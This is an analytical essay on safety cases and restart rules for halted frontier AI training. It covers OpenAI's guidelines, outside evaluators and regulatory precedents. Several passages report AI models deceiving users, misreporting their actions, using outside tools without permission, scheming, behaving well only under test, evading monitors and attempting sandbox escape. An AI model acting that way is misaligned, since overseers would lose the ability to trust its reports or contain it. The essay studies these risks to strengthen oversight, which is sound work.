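Other defeaters do damage in different places:

| Defeater | Alignment | Containment | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors depend on a service that is also an escape route | Stands | Stands | Falls |
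| The model behaves well only in tests, and copies of it held back when attacking the environment | Falls | Falls, unless human attackers supply enough evidence | Keeps the evidence from real incidents, loses the evidence from staged ones |
| Training makes the model more capable than its attackers were | Weaker, because the smaller runs are a poorer guide | Falls from that point in the run | Weaker, because the model may evade monitors that caught earlier ones |

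A model that hides its tendencies is the most serious of these, because it can corrupt the evidence in several branches at once. The problem may grow, as Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If one family of models repairs the sandbox, attacks it and watches the agents inside, all three branches may depend on that family's good behaviour. Giving at least one of these jobs to people or to an unrelated model helps, as with the teams that search for weaknesses.

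### What OpenAI proposed in September 2026

OpenAI's post of 28 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, gives initial guidelines for safety cases. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment.

The technical part has the same three branches as the worked case. According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the alignment branch calls for automated and human review of training data, and for AI agents that find and repair flawed training tasks. Under containment, the developer hardens the sandbox and the systems that host it, and keeps unalterable records of what agents do. The monitoring branch requires a system that catches a high proportion of known kinds of misconduct. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically.

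One alignment measure protects the evidence for monitoring. The Indian Express reports that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If graders penalised suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to omit it while behaving the same way, which would make monitors that read the reasoning less useful. A developer that ignored this could improve its alignment scores and unknowingly lose part of its monitoring branch.

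A team member who did not write the case reviews it first. The reviewer looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case, and internal oversight bodies can read it. The senior leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the case and for the response to any incident. OpenAI reportedly includes this responsibility in performance reviews.

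Even after approval, if someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the developer has to activate a plan for pausing all related training. The logging flaw in the worked case would qualify, and staff could act on it quickly if the safety case listed the assumptions behind each claim.

OpenAI's post is stronger on process than on the standard a case has to meet. Without a published limit on risk, each leader with a veto could apply a different one. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi calls the guidelines far better than current practice but doubts that following all of them would make an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that they aren't concentrated at one level of management.

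He also wants an attempt at misconduct to count as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. In the worked case, a blocked escape does no harm, but the developer can no longer put the chance of an attempt at 20 percent. If it now assumes that the model will try again, the risk rises to 1 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 5 in 1,000, and the safety case fails.

OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines, which it was still putting into practice internally when it announced them. There is no clear record that it completed or published a safety case for that restart. It already had a safety cases programme to draw on, and by 18 November it wrote that it had introduced safety cases as a process, but it did not tie them to the October restart. Someone judging that restart can therefore assess the security work, but not whether anyone put it into an argument with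 a stated level of risk.

### The release that OpenAI shelved

At about the same time, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Its reasons show how evidence can fail to support a claim. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it was also more likely to proceed without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

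Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. The tests had given OpenAI direct evidence against a claim that the model was at least as well aligned as the one already on the market. A comparison like this is a practical standard when nobody can agree on an absolute one, but if the earlier model was not safe enough, a new model that only matches it is not safe enough either.

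The same results need not rule out further training. A developer could still justify an offline training run for a model that oversteps its instructions, if containment and monitoring are strong enough. The dishonesty matters more for training than the overstepping, because staff could not treat the model's reports of its own actions as evidence and would have to check them against independent records.

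OpenAI told the Journal that it hoped to do more RL runs on the same base model (the model before its RL training) and build future GPT-6 models from it. This plan assumes that the bad behaviour came mainly from the later training, or that new training can remove it. To make a safety case for those runs, OpenAI would have to support that assumption. It could, for example, repeat the later training from the same base model with different tasks and compare the results. On 18 November OpenAI still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

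### Criticisms of safety cases

**Confirmation bias.** A team that has to argue that a run is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Feakins and colleagues discuss a criticism by Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", meaning a document that only confirms a decision.

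Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is built from evidence that staff gather throughout development, including a running log of hazards and what was done about them. This answers Greenblatt in principle, but someone still has to put unwelcome findings in the log. *Safety Cases* suggests that reviewers also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. OpenAI's dissent report serves a similar purpose to a risk case on a smaller scale, and it is harder to ignore because the training team must respond to it.

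A dissent report is reliable only to the extent that its author feels free to write candidly. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't settle that dispute from the two statements. But employees who believe dissent is risky will write milder reports whether or not they are right, so a restart rule should explicitly protect whoever writes the dissent report.

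**There is no agreed level of acceptable risk.** The worked case needed a limit of 3 in 1,000, but the method does not supply that number. In other industries, the people affected, including regulators and users, help decide how much remaining risk to tolerate. Feakins and colleagues point out that frontier AI also lacks the established standards that engineers in other fields use to derive their requirements. They add that risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so if extinction counts as infinitely bad, a run with even a tiny chance of causing human extinction has infinite risk.

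One proposal is to apply the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". A company has to keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This works well for ordinary hazards, and it would force a developer to explain why it had not taken an available precaution. But it doesn't really solve the problem of infinite severity, because no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. Someone still has to choose a probability low enough to accept. The principle also depends on how the developer counts the cost of delay, and a developer has every reason to overstate that cost during a halt.

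Evidence about a model's aims is weak. Most alignment arguments are qualitative, and the numbers that exist come from tests the model might recognise. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10 percent of tasks to under 1 percent. That is a large improvement, but the remaining rate could still be far too high for a large run.

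*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows what a more rigorous argument would need. In debate, AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can assess answers that would be hard to check directly. The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the system close to an equilibrium of the debate game, where neither side gains by changing its strategy.
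2. In such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate will not rise past a stated limit, ε, as the system keeps learning during deployment.
4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

The sketch also assumes that the human judges reward correct answers reliably enough. Its final claim is the hardest to apply to a halted RL run. If ε is one in 100,000, a million tasks will include about ten mistakes. That is tolerable if the mistakes are wrong answers to research questions, but not if even one is a successful attack on a hospital.

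When evidence of alignment is weak, a developer can rely less on it and more on containment and monitoring, as OpenAI does during training. This is sensible for now, but InfoCom reports OpenAI's finding that monitoring becomes harder as models grow more capable, so these safeguards may be getting weaker too.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI researchers treat the safety case as something a developer produces once a system exists. They point to aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because test planes haven't crashed. A developer that has already chosen its restart date can easily write a persuasive document to support it.

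A developer seeking to restart can't fully meet this objection, because the model already exists. But it can start the case on the day the halt begins. It can record the top claim, the accepted risk and the pass mark for each test before it has any results, and keep dated versions so that reviewers can see any changes, such as the accepted risk rising from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 during the last week of a halt.

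A restart rule can set pass marks in advance and still allow flexibility by fixing the accepted risk and the tests while letting the developer choose its safeguards. This would respect both sides of a disagreement about safety cases. *Safety Cases* proposes turning successful arguments into hard standards, and Feakins and colleagues answer in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases are valuable because they are flexible.

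The opposite objection is that a safety case demands too little. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer needs only one convincing case and can then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues say this misreads British defence practice, where the case stays open until the equipment goes out of service. For a training run, the developer would have to update the case at each checkpoint, when new results may strengthen or weaken the original claims.

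### Has anyone made a case strong enough for a halt threshold?

No developer appears to have published a full safety case. The published work consists mostly of sketches, templates and partial arguments. The Frontier Model Forum says developers have begun to explore documents inspired by safety cases and ways to estimate the remaining risk from tests of safeguards. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration four weeks after it designated Astra as Critical.

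For a weaker model, the easiest safety argument is that it lacks the ability to cause severe harm. The UK AI Security Institute has published a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. This argument isn't available for a model at the halt threshold, because the model has that ability or the developer can't rule it out. The safety case must then depend entirely on the model's inclinations and the safeguards around it, where the evidence is weakest.

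On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. For the first such level, the criteria would centre on whether people can monitor the model. If developers adopted the rule, they would have to produce the kind of case that is now missing, but InfoCom notes that OpenAI left open how to enforce it.

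Until then, a developer at a halt threshold can make a case for a run much smaller than its largest. It might propose training the model on 10,000 tasks instead of a million, offline, with a person watching throughout and no agent able to contact another. The alignment evidence would be no better, but the model would have fewer chances to act on bad tendencies, and the run would end before the model's capabilities had moved far beyond those of the version the developer had tested.

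## Having outside reviewers check the evidence

Even for a small run, someone has to judge whether the developer's case is sound. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, a colleague of the people who wrote the case looks for flaws in it, and the leaders who can veto the run work for the company that wants to do it. OpenAI says one reason to use outside assessors is to protect against "self-confirmation."

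If external review is a condition for ending a halt, the rule has to specify who chooses the reviewers, what they examine, what they may publish and what happens if they disagree with the developer. If the rule only requires "an external review", a developer could meet it by paying a business partner to read a private summary of a system the developer has since replaced.

### Who chooses and pays

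At present, developers choose their outside reviewers. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if unpaid.

More than 100 AI researchers proposed minimum terms for outside evaluations in an open letter on 18 September 2026, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. They wrote that frontier AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings.

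On the same day, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced an arrangement that seems to conflict with the term on other business. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the evaluation, and Anthropic will pay for it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture, a consulting company, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Accenture could therefore lose much more than the fee if it upset Anthropic, though this doesn't mean that Faculty would soften a finding. Anthropic thinks that pooled or government money should eventually pay for this work.

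Reviewers that refuse payment can also face doubts about their independence. METR takes no money from AI companies, but AFP reports that critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR disclosed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that it also accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

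A restart rule can reduce the pressure on reviewers by requiring the developer to name them and fix their fee before any halt begins. The developer then can't look for a lenient reviewer once it knows how weak its evidence is. If it replaces a reviewer during a halt, it should have to publish the reason.

### Reading the case and testing the safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two kinds of outside assessment. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders check how a developer carried out its own assessment and whether the conclusions follow. In a robustness assessment, they apply their own methods.

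METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) mainly checks the developer's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible, and that this conclusion also applied to future models within a stated scope. METR saw both the full and redacted drafts, so it could judge whether the public version gave a fair impression.

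Reviewers can find a broken step in a safety case by reading it carefully. In the worked case for a large RL run, a reader with the network plans could have noticed that the monitors depended on a service that was also an escape route. But reviewers can't tell from a report whether the attackers who failed to get out were skilled, so they have to attack the system themselves.

The best documented example of such testing comes from two government bodies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI provided unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some safeguards so that the testers could examine others separately. The institute attacked the system, OpenAI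 strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The teams met about once a week, and the institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. By OpenAI's account, the institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

This is a good model for a restart because the same testers came back to test the repaired system. The tests would have to change, since these concerned misuse by customers rather than the containment of a model in training.

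The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI found two vulnerabilities and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. After further analysis, it built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problems within one business day. If CAISI had stopped at its first judgement, it would have passed an unsafe system. A restart timetable should therefore give reviewers more time to find problems than engineers may need to fix them.

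The UK institute has also tested what models are inclined to do. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants to see whether they would sabotage safety research. It also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use. Reviewers could use the same method before a developer's staff regain access to a halted model.

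Public funding avoids part of the payment problem, but both institutes worked with OpenAI under voluntary agreements, so they could not insist on reviewing a restart.

### The METR and Redwood Research exercise

METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August 2026, while OpenAI was still responding to the Hugging Face attack. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher, and OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building, and OpenAI's staff accompanied them.

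The researchers found several vulnerabilities, but by late October they had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI had the right to redact and which appeared on 22 October. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the two organisations could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. They said they had not designed the pilot to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*.

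There are good reasons to keep such a report private, since a detailed account of a working monitor could help people or models evade it. The arrangement succeeded in finding faults for OpenAI to repair. It was much less useful to outsiders, who can't judge from a general summary how serious the faults were or whether the repairs were adequate.

### Why an earlier review does not cover a restart

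The two researchers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August and, after the September halt, resumed frontier training on 1 October. By then the system was larger than the one the researchers had assessed, and OpenAI had changed parts of it in response to their findings.

Those changes probably made the system safer, but a patch can be incomplete, and an expansion adds parts that no outsider has examined. The review is evidence that the July system had certain faults, but it doesn't show how well the later system worked. If the researchers had found nothing wrong in July, that would also have been little evidence about software that engineers wrote in August.

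The exercise also dealt mainly with monitoring, which is one of the three branches in a case for a large RL run. Even an up-to-date version would have supported only that branch, and the other two, alignment and containment, would have needed their own reviewers.

To turn a review like this into a restart review, the researchers would have to repeat their original attacks on the patched system, try related attacks that the engineers had not seen, and confirm that the version they tested was the one that would run. They should then sign a short statement naming that version and the changes that would make their conclusion out of date.

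There was time for such a visit. The exercise ended 17 days before OpenAI restarted the large run, and a second visit should be shorter than the first because the researchers already know the system. The public summary came out eight weeks after the restart, too late for anyone outside to use it in judging the decision.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR published its separate report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, two days before the large run restarted, but the report was not an outside check on the decision to restart. OpenAI and the investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, had agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what they did and why. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned repairs. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims, so METR's report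 provided no outside confirmation that the new monitors would have caught the attack in time.

The investigation is useful as a lesson in how to run a review. OpenAI first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises and gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit it provided a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, and the investigators significantly revised their report. They spent six days there in total. If a restart had depended on their answer after two days, they would have based it on much less evidence.

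They also tested whether the final set was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and trying to trace each one to a transcript. From this they estimated that the agents in their set had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant activity. Any reviewer who has to rely on records the developer chose should run a similar check.

As a sensible precaution, OpenAI had deactivated the research model that had done most of the damage, so the investigators could not run it to test their explanations. If a developer wants to bring such a model back into use, reviewers will need controlled access to it first.

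The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran the same model. METR found that its analysis agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and it could not rule out deliberate deception. Reviewers would be more independent if they used another company's model, though the developer would have to let that model read confidential records.

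METR also acknowledged worrying that it might discourage developers from inviting outside reviewers after future incidents. This concern affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Requiring review before every restart would ease this pressure, since a developer could no longer respond to criticism by going without reviewers.

### Embedded evaluators

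Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on 12 September 2026 to admit them, and Sam Altman then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic said in its September announcement that evaluators would watch models during training, follow decisions and speak directly to employees. They could then learn things that test results can't show, including whether staff disagree about a restart and whether commercial deadlines are affecting its date.

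OpenAI signed its first four agreements on 16 November. thezvi quotes the terms:

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Bearing on a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months studying whether models covertly work against their developer | Could test the alignment branch of a case |
| METR | Looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, setting its own priorities within that run | Could show what smaller tests and monitors missed |
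| Transluce | Spends six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Could show how far to trust a pass |
| Goodfire | Studies the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | Mainly helps OpenAI's own researchers |

These assignments are useful, but they give reviewers less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR, in a report republished by Boise State Public Radio, that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak only to staff OpenAI has approved, though it can propose names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

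For restarts, the larger gap is in what the evaluators will examine. thezvi observes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking whether a company has met its exit condition is that kind of work. A second assignment for Transluce, planned for early 2027, would include how test results affect decisions to release models, and OpenAI could add restart decisions to it.

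Anthropic had published less detail. It was discussing a pilot with METR in September, and METR was investigating Anthropic's incidents by early October. There is no clear public account of what Faculty had examined by December. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic said it would keep training and releasing frontier models while the evaluators worked. Anthropic has therefore not made their approval a general condition for continuing.

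### Publishing a disagreement

An outside reviewer who disagrees in private has little influence on a determined company. OpenAI's 2026 agreements with reviewers varied widely in how much the public could learn about a disagreement. In June, for example, METR (2026) disclosed that its post about GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team.

| Review | OpenAI's control over publication | What reviewers could tell readers about omissions |
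|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Review and approval of the post | That OpenAI had to approve it |
| METR and Redwood on monitoring, July to August | Broad summary only, with a right to redact | No independent disclosure of redactions |
| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face, August | Right to redact non-public information | Whether important information was missing |
| Apollo, agreed in November | Right to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions |

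Apollo's terms with OpenAI suit a restart best. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Readers may still have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both said in September that evaluators should control their own findings. But Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that the companies were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators.

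A restart rule can protect secrets and still let readers see a disagreement. The rule could let the developer redact evidence but require it to disclose which version the reviewers examined, their verdict and the questions they could not answer, since none of these would help an attacker much.

Reviewers also need employees to speak freely. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, two of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, staff should have a written list of what they may tell reviewers without asking first.

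### The White House accord and state measures

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge is voluntary. The one-page accord doesn't specify how auditors should conduct the reviews, Reuters reports, so a company could keep its promise with an audit that doesn't cover restarts. OpenAI cites its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

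Illinois SB 315 and California AB 1405 also concern AI auditing. Whether either could be used for a restart depends on when its duties begin, whether they fall on developers or only on auditors, and whether they cover unreleased models. Rules on auditors' conduct would not by themselves require a halted developer to hire an auditor. A yearly audit could also miss a halt as short as OpenAI's in September, which began and ended within 11 days.

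### Advice, veto and the shortage of reviewers

An exit condition can require either that a review take place or that the reviewers be satisfied. If it requires only a review, the developer can restart even when the reviewers find serious problems. Requiring that they be satisfied prevents this but gives them a veto, which they may use too readily.

A middle course is to let a negative opinion from the reviewers delay the restart for a fixed period, perhaps 14 days. During that time the developer has to answer each objection in writing, and the reviewers say publicly whether the answers changed their minds. The developer can then restart even if the reviewers still object.

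Review also takes time. If OpenAI had waited for a three-week review like the one in July and August, its September halt would have lasted about twice as long. Reviewers who already know the system could work faster by checking only what has changed, which is a strong argument for embedding them. But embedded reviewers may become too close to the people they work with, so at least one reviewer should come from outside the embedded team.

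Few outside reviewers are available; CNBC describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits. The July and August exercise took two people three weeks and dealt mainly with one kind of safeguard. At that rate, reviewing alignment, containment and monitoring in three weeks would take six people. If two developers halted at once, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in July, reviewing both in that time would take twelve.

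Some measures to protect secrets would make the shortage worse. Reuters reports that companies have discussed preventing evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If this applied to whole organisations, METR could not serve both OpenAI and Anthropic. It would be better to restrict only individual reviewers, so that their organisations could work for several developers. This seems feasible, since METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a joint exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

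Requiring reviewers to use company devices and work on the premises makes it harder to steal secrets without limiting what reviewers may conclude. Escorts have a larger drawback because employees may be less candid in front of them, so reviewers should be able to hold interviews in private. Letting the company edit the reviewers' report does the most damage, because information it regards as a trade secret may also be what readers need to judge the risk.

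Even well-qualified reviewers may not reach a verdict. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. A restart rule should therefore state what happens if reviewers answer "we can't tell". Since the developer has the burden of proof, the proposed run should stay halted, but the reviewers could identify a smaller run that the evidence supports. A single outside reader might be able to approve a short offline run within days, leaving the scarce testers free for the largest runs.

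## Requiring a regulator's permission

Outside reviewers can hold up a restart only as far as the developer has agreed to let them. A public authority can do more if the law requires its approval for the restart. US authorities have used this kind of power over drug trials, a nuclear plant and an airliner. They also halted a line of virus research by withholding funding, which is a weaker power.

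| Halt | Dates | Exit condition | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical hold on a drug trial | Rule dates from 1987, with a deadline for the agency since 1998 | The company corrects the problems or otherwise satisfies the agency | Usually the director of the division reviewing the drug | Agency lifts or keeps the hold and gives reasons |
| Davis-Besse nuclear plant | 13 March 2002 to 8 March 2004 | Six commitments and a restart checklist | Regional head of the nuclear regulator | Restart, then five years of independent assessments |
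| Boeing 737 MAX | 13 March 2019 to 18 November 2020 in the US; 12 March 2019 to 27 January 2021 in the EU | None of a technical kind at first; later, a redesign and new training | Each aviation authority for its own airspace | Return to service, one aircraft at a time |
| Funding for gain-of-function research | 17 October 2014 to 19 December 2017 | Adoption of a new policy | US health officials, under White House guidance | Review of each proposal before funding |

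### The clinical hold

A company that wants to test an unapproved drug on people in the United States generally has to file an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency can respond with a clinical hold, an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one already under way. FDA guidance distinguishes complete holds from partial ones, so some of the work may be able to continue. Under the FDA regulation, 21 CFR 312.42, a hold proceeds as follows:

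1. Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the agency first tries to settle the problem with the company.
2. The order identifies the studies it covers and briefly explains why. A written explanation follows within 30 days.
3. The company asks in writing for the agency to lift the hold and sends a complete response to the issues in the order.
4. The agency has 30 calendar days to lift or keep the hold, in writing and with reasons.
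5. The company may not resume until the agency notifies it, even if the 30 days have passed.

Congress imposed the 30-day deadline, and the FDA wrote it into its rules in 1998. If the agency misses the deadline, the trial stays stopped. The regulation has the opposite default for an application that has gone inactive, for example because no patients have entered a trial for two years. The company submits a new plan and may resume after 30 days unless the agency objects. A law on AI restarts would have to choose between these defaults. The stricter default makes more sense after a halt, because otherwise an overworked agency could allow a dangerous run by failing to review it in time.

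The deadline is weaker than it looks because the countdown starts only when the agency has a complete response, and an agency that wants more time can find something missing. The FDA has published guidance on how to submit a response that its staff will recognise as complete, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The exit condition is broad. A company can correct the problem, or it can show with new evidence that the danger was smaller than it seemed, as under Meta's safety framework. The phrase "otherwise satisfies the agency" is no more precise than "sufficient" in OpenAI's framework. But an agency official, rather than the company, decides whether the condition has been met, and has to give reasons. A company that disagrees can ask for reconsideration and suggest that the agency consult outside experts.

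### Davis-Besse

On 6 March 2002, during a refuelling shutdown, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through small cracks for a long time and corroded the steel. A week later, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent the operator, FirstEnergy, a letter recording six commitments, which included preserving the damaged parts as evidence, finding the root cause, checking the rest of the cooling system for similar damage, and obtaining NRC approval before restarting.

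The commission then set up an oversight panel under Manual Chapter 0350, its procedure for plants in long shutdowns. The panel's NRC charter lists eight members, including the senior inspector based at the plant. In August 2002, five months after the letter, the panel issued a restart checklist. The final version had 31 items and appears in the NRC's *EA-03-214* (2004), the letter approving the restart. Nine items concerned the lid or its replacement. Others covered the accuracy of FirstEnergy's records, its system for finding and correcting faults, its management, and whether its staff were ready to run the plant.

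The panel updated the checklist three times as its inspections continued, and an operator could fairly complain that the requirements kept changing. But each version was dated, and the NRC documented its reason for closing every item, so an outsider could check whether a new demand followed from a new finding.

The NRC found FirstEnergy's account of the technical root cause plausible but concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to determine how the damage had developed. It accepted this uncertainty because FirstEnergy had replaced the damaged lid with one from a cancelled plant in Michigan. An AI developer that can't explain a model's behaviour could similarly abandon that model and resume from an earlier checkpoint. The comparison is imperfect because a retrained model may learn the same behaviour again from the same tasks.

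The NRC also allowed the restart although inspectors still found deficiencies in the plant's system for correcting faults. They judged the system good enough for a restart and obtained commitments to improve it. They were stricter about how staff ran the plant. After an inspection in December 2003 found problems, a second team had to confirm that FirstEnergy had resolved them. Inspectors also observed the plant around the clock.

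James Caldwell, the NRC's regional administrator, approved the restart on 8 March 2004 after finding "reasonable assurance" that the plant could operate safely. With the approval, the NRC ordered independent assessments of the plant's operations, engineering, correction of faults and safety culture every year for five years. The panel stayed in place until it could confirm that the plant was performing safely over time. Under the 2023 edition of the manual chapter, the regional administrator still makes the restart decision, but two senior officials must review it and concur.

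### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor set off MCAS, flight control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to give pilots a revised emergency procedure, and the aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on the software. This interim safeguard relied on crews recognising the problem and reacting quickly, and the crew in the second crash could not regain control. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) found that the crews had not reacted as Boeing had assumed. An AI developer makes a similar assumption if it restarts because it expects staff to respond to alerts, so a regulator should want to see the results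 of drills.

The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, a day after EASA. Its emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), set no technical condition for ending the grounding. The head of the agency would lift the order once he decided it was no longer needed to address an emergency. But the order let the agency authorise test flights to support design changes, so Boeing could gather the evidence it needed to end the grounding.

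The criteria came later, when the FAA identified seven safety issues. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors, act only once per event and leave pilots enough control to recover. The review also uncovered a computer fault that hadn't caused the crashes. It was extremely unlikely, but pilots would have had to correct it quickly, and Boeing added a monitor to catch it.

The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) shows how much had to happen before the decision:

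- Airline crews tested the workload in the cockpit in December 2019.
- The FAA and Boeing flew the certification tests in mid-2020, and the FAA completed its final software audit that September.
- Authorities from the US, Brazil, Canada and Europe jointly evaluated the pilot training.
- The public commented on the design changes and, separately, on the training.
- A panel of experts who had not worked on the original approval, some of them from NASA and the US Air Force, reviewed Boeing's fixes.

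The FAA lifted the US grounding on 18 November 2020, but its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) required operators to complete the corrections on each existing aircraft before flying it again. The FAA also inspected every newly built aircraft itself. A regulator could treat AI training the same way, by approving a standard for secure training environments and then checking each environment before work resumes in it.

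EASA made its own decision two months later. It ran its own simulator sessions, and in some failure scenarios the results differed from those in Boeing's documents. It prohibited one kind of high-precision navigation that the FAA's process had left available, and for one autopilot limit it assumed that pilots would need one second, rather than half a second, to recognise a problem. Boeing also agreed to do further work after the aircraft returned to service, including a study of the cockpit alerts within 12 months.

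### The pause on gain-of-function funding

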